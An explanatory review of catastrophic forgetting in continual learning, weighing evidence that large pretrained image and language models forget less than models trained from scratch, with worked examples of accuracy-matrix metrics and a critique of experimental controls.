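# Do large pretrained models forget less than models trained from scratch in continual learning?

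## The question and how forgetting is measured

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data sources while keeping its ability on the earlier ones. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way do this badly. If a network learns to tell cats from dogs and then trains only on pictures of cows and horses, its accuracy on cats and dogs usually falls quickly and by a large amount. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

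In 1986, Hinton and colleagues supposed that the many small weight changes needed for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that even a little training on new data made small networks lose much of what they had learned from old data. The networks have enough capacity for both tasks, since the same network learns both if it sees their examples mixed together. They forget because gradient descent moves each weight in whatever direction lowers the error on the current examples, and once the old examples are gone, that error no longer reflects damage to the old task. Companies often avoid this by retraining from scratch on all their data, which is expensive.

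Since 2021, several groups have reported that large pretrained models, which have trained on a big general dataset before the sequence begins, forget much less than from-scratch models, which start the sequence with random weights. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, make the general claim that pretrained networks resist forgetting significantly better than randomly initialised ones, and that this resistance grows with the size of both the model and the pretraining dataset. Most of their experiments concern image classification.

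Pretrained models might forget less because they start with features that already serve many purposes, so each new task should need only modest changes and should disturb the old tasks less. A model trained from scratch builds its features from the first task's data, so they suit that task and perhaps little else, and training on the second task overwrites them with the different features it needs. *Transfer without Forgetting* (2022) gives some direct support. It tracked the weights of a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, that was pretrained on a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection and then trained on successive groups of classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The weights stayed near their starting values in every layer except those in the last block.

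"Pretraining" covers several procedures, which may not reduce forgetting equally. According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Cossu and colleagues found that self-supervised pretraining, whose targets come from the data itself, considerably reduced forgetting, while pretraining on human labels hurt performance. Ramasesh and colleagues found that both kinds helped.

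### Three settings

How hard a sequence of tasks is depends heavily on what the model must do at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) divides these requirements into three settings that most of the field now uses.

In task-incremental learning, the model receives each test input along with the identity of its task. After learning to tell cats from dogs, then cows from horses, it only has to choose within the right pair. It can use a separate output layer for each task or even a separate network, and with separate networks it forgets nothing.

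In class-incremental learning, the model isn't told which task an input comes from and must choose among all the classes it has seen so far. The same model must now tell a cat from a cow, even though it never saw the two together in training.

In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay the same while the inputs change, as when a system learns to drive in one kind of weather after another. The model is not told which domain an input comes from, and it uses the same output layer for all domains.

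Much of the evidence that pretrained models forget less comes from the task-incremental setting, the easiest of the three. Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2023) use only this setting in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*. Ramasesh and colleagues also mostly give each task its own output layer, though they add a domain-incremental experiment.

### Basic methods

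Sequential fine-tuning is the baseline. It trains the model on each task in turn, starting from the weights learned on the previous task, without any method to reduce forgetting.

Replay mixes a small set of saved examples from each earlier task, or imitations generated by a second model, into later training. The training loss is the loss on current data plus the loss on replayed data. Replay requires storage and extra computation, and it cannot be used where old data must be deleted.

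Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no old examples once a task is over. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to earlier tasks:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of the previous task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ estimates the weight's importance from the average squared gradient on the old data. The penalty for changing a weight grows with $F_i$, so a weight with $F_i$ near zero can change almost freely.

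LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns an addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Forgetting can still occur, because training on a second task with the same $B$ and $A$ overwrites the values learned on the first.

Freezing goes further and changes none of the pretrained weights. Only a small classifier on top learns, using the network's activations as fixed inputs. Mehta and colleagues point out that such a network doesn't forget, by construction. However, it can't improve its features for a task they suit poorly, and fine-tuning the weights is typically more accurate.

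Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias compared several of these methods on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks of ten classes. Joint training uses all the data at once and serves as the upper reference. The figures are final accuracy in per cent, averaged over tasks.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
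| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

EWC nearly matches joint training in the first column but is close to useless in the last. Sequential fine-tuning does about as badly as it can in the class-incremental setting. On a simpler benchmark of handwritten digits, split into five pairs, it scored 19.9 per cent, almost exactly what a network would get by classifying the last pair perfectly and everything else wrongly. The CIFAR-100 networks were not trained entirely from scratch. Their early layers were pretrained on CIFAR-10, a similar photo set with ten other classes, and the experimenters froze them because freezing worked at least as well for every method.

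### The accuracy matrix

The usual bookkeeping comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After the model finishes each task, the experimenter tests it on every task and writes the results in a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. With $T$ tasks, average final accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}$$

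Backward transfer is the average change in each earlier task between the moment the model learned it and the end:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

A negative value means that later training did harm. A positive one means that later tasks improved the earlier ones, which does happen.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure the loss from the best score the model ever had on the task before the final stage:

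$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{i<T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}\right)$$

Forgetting and backward transfer have the same size but opposite signs when each task's score peaks right after the model learns it. They can differ in size otherwise. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, a task scores 0.7 when first learned, rises to 0.8 after the next task, then drops to 0.6 and 0.5. Forgetting is 0.3, while backward transfer is −0.2.

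An invented example shows how the numbers behave. Model A learns three tasks in turn, reaching 80 per cent on each.

| Model A | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 80 | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 58 | 80 | – |
| After training on task 3 | 40 | 55 | 80 |

Its average final accuracy is (40 + 55 + 80)/3, or 58.3. It lost 40 points on task 1 and 25 on task 2, so its forgetting is 32.5 and its backward transfer is −32.5. The next table compares it with two others. Learning accuracy, which Mehta and colleagues also report, is the score on each task immediately after training on it, averaged over tasks.

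| Model | Scores when learned | Scores at the end | Learning accuracy | Average final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 80, 80 | 40, 55, 80 | 80.0 | 58.3 | 32.5 |
| B | 95, 95, 95 | 88, 91, 95 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 5.5 |
| C | 50, 30, 30 | 48, 29, 30 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 1.5 |

Model C forgets least because it learned little to begin with, so ranking models by forgetting alone would put a poor model first. Final accuracy depends on both learning and forgetting through the identity $\text{ACC} = \text{LA} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}$, where LA is learning accuracy. It equals what the model learned minus a share of what it lost, and neither part alone determines it.

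Average accuracy also has a limitation, because it does not separate forgetting from failure to learn. A model that scores 0 per cent on the first task and 100 on the second has the same average as one that scores 100 and 0, although the first model forgot the old task and the second never learned the new one. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore pair forgetting with intransigence, the gap between the model's score on a new task and that of a reference model trained on all the data so far. If the reference scored 95 throughout, Model C's intransigence would be 45, 65 and 65 points.

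Model C has real counterparts. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a study of robot-control models, found that some from-scratch models showed low forgetting because they had failed to learn the new tasks. The study also found that the plain measure penalises whichever model learned more, since a fall from 90 per cent to zero counts as 0.90 and a fall from 40 to zero as only 0.40, though both are total losses. It therefore divides each drop by the score the model started from. That is sensible but does not correct the ranking above, because relative forgetting at the end of the sequence is about 41 per cent for A, 5.8 for B and 3.7 for C.

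In the class-incremental setting, the accuracy difference also counts the effect of a harder task as forgetting. A classifier that has just learned the digits 0 and 1 chooses between two answers, but four tasks later it chooses among ten, so part of any fall in accuracy comes from having more classes to choose from. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) objects to the measure for this reason, because it combines forgetting with confusion between similar classes.

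The gap between sequential and joint training is also an imperfect measure of forgetting. In *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) divided image datasets at random into four chunks and trained a network on one chunk after another. They saved a copy of the network after each chunk, so that nothing could be lost, and trained a classifier on the combined features of all the copies. A network trained on all the data accumulated so far still did better. Seeing examples together evidently helps a network find features they share, and the paper concludes that replay works partly by restoring this benefit. A pretrained model that keeps up with joint training may therefore do so partly for reasons other than better retention.

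### Two things a model can forget

All the measures above concern forgetting of earlier tasks in the sequence. A pretrained model can also lose abilities it had before the sequence began, which is forgetting of pretraining. The survey *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) calls losses on previous tasks "horizontal forgetting". It also distinguishes adaptation across time and domains from "vertical" adaptation, in which a general model becomes more specialised.

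*Transfer without Forgetting* reports that pretraining was associated with less change in the weights during the task sequence, but that the network quickly forgot the pretraining task once it began training on the new ones. *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning* (2023) found a similar loss in language models. The general usefulness of their internal representations, their syntactic knowledge and their semantic knowledge all deteriorated over a task sequence. Training on general linguistic tasks beforehand reduced the damage.

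A model trained from scratch has no pretrained knowledge to lose, so it can be compared with a pretrained model only on how much each forgets of earlier tasks. A pretrained model might forget much less of those tasks while still losing much of the useful knowledge it gained in pretraining.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Pretrained and from-scratch models tend to differ in many ways besides their starting weights, so an experiment has to control at least four other factors to attribute a difference in forgetting to pretraining.

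A fair comparison should first match architecture and size, because larger networks sometimes forget less for reasons unrelated to pretraining. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* mainly compares pretrained models of about 3 billion parameters with from-scratch models of 15 to 26 million, but it also includes a cleaner test that trains one architecture from three different starting points. Which weights can change during training also matters. One of the study's large models uses LoRA for its language and action parts, and the other has frozen vision and language components.

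A pretrained model and one trained from scratch should be equally accurate on a task before they train on later ones. Otherwise, the comparison mixes better learning with better retention. Ramasesh and colleagues stopped training their pretrained ResNets on the first task once they were as accurate as the from-scratch networks. Mehta and colleagues changed only the initial weights, and used enough data or enough passes over it that both models could reach similar accuracy. This worked for text, but on a sequence of five varied image datasets the pretrained network still started with higher accuracy.

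The number of training steps and the learning rate can change the answer on their own. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained the same small network on a sequence of rotated-digit tasks, varying only the number of passes over each task's data. Backward transfer went from −0.08 with one pass to −0.25 with two and −0.40 with five. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that larger networks forgot less in earlier work, but that this benefit vanished with longer training. The robot study trained its large models for 10,000 steps per task and its small ones for 50 passes over the data, and it used a learning rate four times lower for one of the large models.

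This control conflicts with the previous one. A pretrained model usually reaches a given accuracy in fewer steps, so equalising accuracy often makes the amount of training unequal, and vice versa. Ramasesh and colleagues partly address this by plotting what they call a forgetting frontier. They train on the second task at many learning rates, record accuracy on both tasks at many points during training, and keep the best trade-offs. This lets them compare two models at the same accuracy on the new task, even if the models reached it with different learning rates or numbers of steps. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses a similar frontier to compare small language models that differ only in their pretraining.

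Finally, the pretraining data should not overlap with the test data. If a network has already seen thousands of labelled castles, it has a head start on a later task about castles, and what looks like retention may be prior knowledge. Mehta and colleagues removed 267 classes from ImageNet before pretraining so that none resembled a class in CIFAR-100. Ramasesh and colleagues acknowledge that the CIFAR images are similar in content to parts of their pretraining set, and they added house numbers and clip art as more distant tests. Removing such overlap is far harder for a model pretrained on text from much of the web, and it is reasonable to assume by default that its training data overlaps with a public benchmark.

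## Image classifiers of increasing size, pretrained and from scratch

The claim that large pretrained models forget less became prominent in 2022, when Ramasesh and colleagues at Google presented their study at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Mehta and colleagues had posted a similar finding in December 2021. The Google team compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch, and also varied model size and the amount of pretraining. Their conclusion about size has been harder to reproduce than their conclusion about pretraining.

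### Two halves of CIFAR-10

The team used eight image classifiers of two kinds. Five were ResNets, which slide small filters across the image, and had 14.0 to 62.6 million parameters. The other three were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another by attention, much as a language model relates words. They had 5.7, 19.6 and 86.7 million parameters. The team first trained all eight to classify images from ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million photos in some 26,000 categories.

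The main test split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks. Task A was airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and Task B was dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The setting was task-incremental, with a separate output layer for each task. Training lasted 500 steps per task, or about ten passes over each task's 25,000 images.

The team compared the models by their forgetting frontiers, the best Task B accuracy each model reached at each level of Task A accuracy. The transformers' learning rates on Task B ranged from 0.001 to 0.01.

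Suppose a model passes through four points: 97 per cent on A with 85 on B, 95 with 93, 94 with 91, and 90 with 96. The third point is worse than the second on both tasks, so it is dropped, and the other three form the frontier. A better model's frontier lies further out. Since the frontier consists of the best trade-offs, picked after the fact, it shows what a model can achieve with well-chosen settings. Someone who no longer has Task A data could not tell when to stop training, and might do worse.

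Larger pretrained models achieved better trade-offs between Task A and Task B accuracy. The 5.7-million-parameter transformer lost about 6.5 per cent of its Task A accuracy while learning Task B, and the 86.7-million-parameter transformer lost less than half a per cent. Ramasesh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a ResNet-18 lost close to 40 per cent on this kind of split with no countermeasure, 20 per cent with EWC and 5 per cent with replay.

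These numbers alone aren't enough to conclude that size protects a model from forgetting, because accuracy and the quality of the pretrained features rose with size. After full fine-tuning, the largest transformer scored 99.4 per cent on Task A, against 95.3 per cent for the smallest. In pretraining, it had learned to name the right ImageNet-21k category 48 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for the smallest.

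### Longer sequences, other images and more pretraining

Forgetting stayed low over a longer sequence of tasks. The team split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and trained the largest transformer on each in turn for 200 steps. It lost an average of 1.8 per cent accuracy per task, and at most 2.9 per cent. Larger models also forgot less in a domain-incremental test, where the images within a class changed, for instance from dolphins to whales for aquatic mammals.

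The team also repeated the two-task test on six other datasets. To judge how far each one was from the pretraining data, they compared a classifier trained on frozen features with full fine-tuning. If the frozen features do nearly as well, the dataset is probably close to the pretraining data. For each dataset they also fitted a power law, in which the best average error over the two tasks is proportional to the number of parameters raised to some exponent. Doubling the parameters halves the error if the exponent is −1, but cuts it by only about a fifth if the exponent is −0.31.

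| Dataset | Exponent, transformers | Exponent, ResNets | ResNet101 accuracy, frozen features (%) | ResNet101 accuracy, full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | −0.99 | −1.53 | 97.2 | 95.8 |
| Pets | −0.70 | −0.89 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| Birds | −0.40 | −0.62 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| Cars | −0.40 | −0.47 | 62.1 | 71.1 |
| Clip art | −0.38 | −0.62 | 39.8 | 75.4 |
| House numbers | −0.31 | −1.06 | 38.2 | 89.9 |

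Larger models did better on every dataset, including clip art and house numbers, which pretraining had prepared them for least. The transformers gained less from size on unfamiliar datasets, although the bird dataset didn't fit this pattern, and the ResNets showed no clear pattern. The exact exponents are only rough, because each transformer fit uses three models. The error measures both forgetting and failure to learn, so it can fall with size even if forgetting doesn't.

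More pretraining also helped. The team saved copies of the middle-sized transformer at five points in its pretraining, from 50,000 to 250,000 steps, and each later copy had a better frontier. They found no model or task for which longer pretraining made the frontier worse. With a sixteenth of the pretraining data, roughly as many images as the standard ImageNet set, the same transformer lost only about 3 per cent on split CIFAR-10, so most of the benefit didn't require an enormous dataset.

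The result on pretraining length may not hold for a model with little spare capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that longer pretraining left a 6-million-parameter language model with less spare capacity and made it forget more.

### The control for accuracy

The pretrained models might forget less merely because they were better at Task A. To control for this, Ramasesh and colleagues stopped training the pretrained ResNets on Task A once they matched the accuracy of from-scratch ResNets of the same size. Both kinds then learned Task B.

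The from-scratch networks lost considerably more Task A accuracy than the pretrained ones, even though both started from the same level. The pretrained networks also improved with size despite the handicap, while the frontier for the from-scratch networks hardly moved between 14 and 62.6 million parameters. The team concluded that a model has to be pretrained to benefit from scale.

This is the best evidence in the study, and it rules out the simplest alternative explanation. But the from-scratch ResNets trained for 15,000 steps on each task, or about 300 passes over the data, while the ordinary pretrained ones trained for 500 steps, or about ten passes. Longer training alone can increase forgetting, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found, so it may explain some of the extra forgetting in the from-scratch networks.

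The frontier partly answers this objection because it includes scores from early in Task B training, before the from-scratch networks had taken all their steps. But those networks may not have learned much of Task B by then. It's also debatable whether the difference in steps is a flaw, since a pretrained model needs few steps because it already has useful features, and anyone who uses one gets that benefit. However, the control can't show whether pretrained models forget less because their weights withstand training better, which is the stronger claim, or only because they need less of the training that causes forgetting.

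Training the pretrained networks on Task B for 15,000 steps as well would help separate them. The team tested longer training only on Task A, where ten times more fine-tuning than the model needed did not increase forgetting.

Early stopping may have introduced a smaller bias. If a pretrained network stops training on Task A before reaching its best accuracy, and the two tasks share features, training on Task B might also improve its Task A accuracy and hide some of the forgetting. A from-scratch network that has converged on Task A has no such room to improve.

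The control also covers only ResNets. Vision transformers learn poorly from small datasets, and the middle-sized one reached no more than 75 per cent on five CIFAR-10 classes from scratch, against more than 98 per cent with pretraining. The team therefore had no usable from-scratch transformer to match with the pretrained ones. The study's most striking result, the fall from 6.5 per cent to under half a per cent, comes from comparing pretrained models only with one another.

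### Trace overlap and the orthogonality explanation

To explain the pattern, the team looked at how the models represent different classes. They took the activations of the layer just below the output and asked how much the activations for one class resemble those for another. Write $f_A$ for the matrix with one row per image of class A and one column per feature, and $f_B$ for the same matrix for class B. The trace overlap is

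$$S_{AB} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_{AB}\Theta_{AB}^{\top})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_{AA}\Theta_{AA}^{\top})\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_{BB}\Theta_{BB}^{\top})}}, \qquad \Theta_{AB} = f_A f_B^{\top}$$

The matrix $\Theta_{AB}$ holds the inner product of every class A image with every class B image. The numerator is the sum of their squares, and the denominator rescales it so that the lengths of the feature vectors don't matter.

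With one image per class, a network with two features might give the activations (2, 1) for a cat and (1, 2) for a truck. The overlap is their squared inner product divided by the product of their squared lengths, which is 4²/(5 × 5) = 0.64. If the truck gave (−1, 2) instead, the two representations would be orthogonal and the overlap would be zero.

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain why orthogonal representations should protect old tasks. They consider a simplified network that freezes its features $g_\mu(x)$ after the first task and goes on training only the output weights. A gradient step on a new image $x'$ changes each output weight in proportion to that image's features. With learning rate $\eta$, the output for an old image $x$ therefore changes by

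$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}\sum_{\mu} g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x')$$

The sum is the inner product of the two images' features. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss gradient of −1, a step on the truck at (1, 2) moves the cat's output by 0.4, while a step on the truck at (−1, 2) doesn't change it. In the real experiment, each task had its own output layer, so any forgetting had to come from changes in the layers below. The 2020 paper extends its argument to separate output layers.

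The measurements from 2022 are consistent with this account. After training on Task A, the average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 in a from-scratch ResNet101 and 0.466 in a pretrained one. Overlap was lower in larger pretrained models but showed no clear trend with size in the from-scratch ResNets, and forgetting followed the same pattern.

But this evidence is correlational, because the team measured overlap in models that also differed in starting weights and training time. Either difference could reduce both overlap and forgetting without one causing the other, and so could a property such as the flatness of the minimum, which Mehta and colleagues emphasise. Showing that orthogonality itself reduces forgetting would require changing the overlap while holding the other factors fixed.

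Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu came closer to such an experiment in their 2020 paper. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and added a third category, "other", filled with images from classes outside both tasks. This led the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it could reduce forgetting when the network was then trained on the second task.

In their theory, forgetting can also be low when overlap is high. If the second task is identical to the first, the overlap is complete and the model forgets nothing. When they mixed images from the two tasks in varying proportions, forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. A pretrained model might therefore forget little because it represents its tasks very differently or because it represents them almost identically. Those two explanations would predict different results on new tasks.

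### What happened to ImageNet accuracy

Ramasesh and colleagues also tested how much the models forgot of the pretraining set, ImageNet-21k, after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 or on the house numbers. The losses were severe in most cases, although the researchers note that one might expect little loss given how large the pretraining set was.

| Model | ImageNet-21k accuracy after pretraining (%) | After CIFAR-10 (%) | After house numbers (%) |
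|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet26 | 37.9 | 12.3 | 0.01 |
| ResNet200 | 44.6 | 20.8 | 0.3 |
| Transformer, 5.7M | 27.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| Transformer, 19.6M | 37.0 | 32.2 | 7.8 |
| Transformer, 86.7M | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.2 |

ResNet200 forgot very little in the two-task CIFAR-10 test, but after learning to read house numbers it could classify almost nothing in ImageNet-21k. A model can therefore forget little within a sequence of tasks and still forget nearly everything it learned in pretraining. The house numbers probably did more harm because the pretrained features suited them badly, as the frozen-feature scores above suggest, so the networks had to change more to learn them.

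Larger models forgot less here too, at least among the transformers. After training on the house numbers, the largest transformer kept about 63 per cent of its original accuracy and the smallest about 3 per cent. Accuracy collapsed in all the ResNets.

A fall in accuracy can overstate what a network has lost, because its features may stop matching the output layer while still carrying the same information. *Transfer without Forgetting* avoids this problem by applying a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an image's features directly with those of labelled examples, to the upper layers of a pretrained ResNet-18. Accuracy on the pretraining data still fell during the task sequence. The paper infers that only the first task benefits fully from pretraining, since each later task starts from weights that have drifted further from the pretrained ones.

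### Does width help without pretraining?

*Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2022, first posted in October 2021) soon provided a counterexample to the claim that networks trained from scratch gain nothing from size. The experiments started from random weights and varied the networks' width, the number of units or channels in each layer. They used a small network on five tasks of rotated digits, and a WideResNet (a ResNet with extra channels) on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks. The networks trained for five passes over each task's data.

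| Network | Width | Average final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) | Learning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, rotated digits | 32 units | 65.9 | 36.9 | 95.5 |
| Two-layer network, rotated digits | 2,048 units | 75.2 | 26.7 | 96.6 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1× | 47.1 | 37.3 | 81.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 8× | 59.7 | 29.4 | 87.5 |

The wider networks forgot less and also learned each task slightly better, so they did not forget less because they had learned less. Adding depth didn't help. With about 3.6 million parameters in each case, a WideResNet with 10 layers forgot 29.4 points and a thinner one with 28 layers forgot 36.2. A study that enlarges models mainly by adding layers, like the one of ResNets with 26 to 200 layers, might therefore miss the benefit of width.

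To explain the effect, Mirzadeh and colleagues start from a single gradient step on task 2. The step changes the loss on task 1 by roughly $-\eta\,\langle \nabla L_1, \nabla L_2\rangle$, minus the learning rate times the inner product of the two tasks' gradients. If the gradients are orthogonal, the loss on task 1 barely changes. They found that in wider networks, gradients for different tasks were closer to orthogonal and the weights moved a shorter distance. In theory, very wide networks enter a "lazy" regime, where the weights barely leave their starting values and the internal features hardly change.

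In earlier experiments, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found no such benefit. They varied the width of three kinds of network trained from scratch, over a roughly tenfold range of parameters. The wider networks learned the tasks better but lost nearly the same share of their accuracy. The researchers trained every network until it fitted its training data perfectly.

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, identified training length as the likely cause of the disagreement. Their wider WideResNets forgot less only when training was short. When the networks trained to high accuracy on each task, the benefit disappeared, and the weights moved a long way even in the widest networks. They attribute the benefit in short training mainly to wider networks having learned less, so they had less to forget. This doesn't fit the results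 of Mirzadeh and colleagues, whose wider networks had learned more.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* offers a way to reconcile these results. It varies how much a network's features change during training, from almost nothing (the "lazy" regime) to a great deal (the "rich" regime). Under the usual way of scaling a network, widening it also makes it lazier, and forgetting falls. When the networks were scaled so that the amount of feature change stayed constant, extra width no longer reduced forgetting. Long training and large learning rates push a network towards the rich regime, which would explain why the benefit vanished for Wenger and colleagues. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) similarly finds that width helps in the lazy regime when training stops early.

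Lazy networks, which can't change their features, learn new tasks less well. In the ResNet experiments on split CIFAR-10, final accuracy was highest with a fairly low but nonzero amount of feature change, and this amount was about the same at every width.

One of these experiments also bears on pretraining. It split TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, into tasks of different sizes. When each task had many classes, such as five tasks of 40, the network learned features in the first task that were useful for the later ones, and then changed them little. Wider networks then forgot less and reached higher final accuracy. The paper calls this a "pretraining effect" and presents it as a reproduction of the link that Ramasesh and colleagues found between size and pretraining. A first task of 40 classes is far smaller than a pretraining set of 14 million photos, but the experiment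 suggests why pretraining and scale might work together. With good initial features, the network has less to relearn, so it stays in the regime where extra width helps.

Even where width helps, the gains shrink as networks get wider. Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, derived a bound on how far a network's outputs on an old task can drift. The bound is proportional to $W^{-\beta}$, where $W$ is the width and $\beta$ depends on the data. They assumed that the weights of wider networks move less from their starting values, which they checked by experiment. Their fits gave $\beta$ of about 0.31 for rotated digits and 0.12 for rotated pictures of clothing, so halving the bound would take a network about nine times wider for the digits and more than 300 times wider for the clothing. They tested widths up to 65,536 units and saw the gains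 level off.

Networks trained from scratch also forget a lot even when they are very wide. The widest one lost about 29 points on CIFAR-100, while the largest pretrained transformer lost 1.8 per cent per task on a ten-task version of the same dataset. The architectures and the number of tasks differ, so this is a rough comparison, but pretraining appears to matter far more than width.

### Later tests of size

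Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment on language. They took pretrained language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters and trained them on film reviews for 1,500 steps, then on English Wikipedia for 10,000. The best joint accuracy on the two datasets improved with size, but without the clean power law of the image experiments. Every model was pretrained, so the effect of pretraining can't be determined from this experiment.

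Later results are mixed. Cossu, Carta and colleagues (2022), *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*, found no significant difference between vision models with 12 and 24 layers. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* found the reverse of the ResNet result in robot control, where larger from-scratch models forgot less. Forgetting fell from 0.110 for the smallest model to −0.048 for the largest, and the negative value means that performance on earlier tasks improved slightly. Some from-scratch models in that study forgot little because they had learned little, so these numbers should be checked against learning accuracy before they are treated as evidence against Ramasesh and colleagues.

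Recent studies of language models mostly measure the loss of abilities acquired before fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether larger models forget less by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but at every size, high accuracy on the new task came with a substantial loss on other benchmarks. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that larger models forgot only marginally less after instruction tuning, and *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most of the abilities it tested.

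Comparisons that give every model the same amount of new training can also be misleading. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), forgetting across the Pythia family of language models fell from 3.1 nats (a unit of loss) at 160 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion. But with a fixed amount of text, a larger model receives fewer training tokens per parameter, and the large models forgot too when trained on more text. The 2022 vision transformers likewise all trained for 500 steps, whatever their size. Comparing them along frontiers, at equal accuracy on Task B, avoids much of this problem, because a model that had barely trained would have low accuracy on the new task.

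## Matched text and image models, and the flat-minimum explanation

In the matched-accuracy test by Ramasesh and colleagues, the from-scratch networks trained for far more steps than the pretrained ones. Mehta and colleagues avoided this problem by training one architecture twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones, with every other setting the same. They proposed that pretrained models forget less because they settle in flatter regions of the loss, where later weight changes do less harm. The comparison is good evidence that pretraining reduces forgetting, but the explanation is less well supported, especially for text.

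### Same architecture, different starting weights

The text model was DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter language model pretrained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. The image model was an 11-million-parameter ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, without the 267 classes that overlapped with CIFAR-100. These classes were removed in whole groups, so because CIFAR-100 includes castles, palaces, monasteries and churches were removed too.

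The models learned five sequences of tasks in the task-incremental setting. The table gives results for sequential fine-tuning, averaged over five random task orders, with forgetting in percentage points and learning accuracy in per cent.

| Task sequence | Forgetting, from scratch | Forgetting, pretrained | Learning accuracy, from scratch | Learning accuracy, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo question topics, 5 tasks of 2 | 26.4 | 9.5 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
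| Five different text datasets | 36.7 | 16.7 | 73.6 | 77.7 |
| Half of CIFAR-100, 5 tasks of 10 classes | 23.7 | 7.1 | 66.4 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks of 5 classes | 39.1 | 13.8 | 78.0 | 95.8 |
| Five different image datasets | 51.5 | 38.3 | 85.2 | 95.5 |

The Yahoo sequence is the cleanest comparison because each task had about 279,000 training examples, enough for the from-scratch model to come within a point of the pretrained model's accuracy. With equal training, the pretrained model still forgot only about a third as much as the from-scratch one. The learning rate of 0.00002 is typical for fine-tuning a pretrained model, though, and a from-scratch model might do better with another.

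On images, the pretrained network learned each task better than the one trained from scratch and still lost fewer accuracy points. It had more accuracy to lose, which would tend to make its forgetting look larger.

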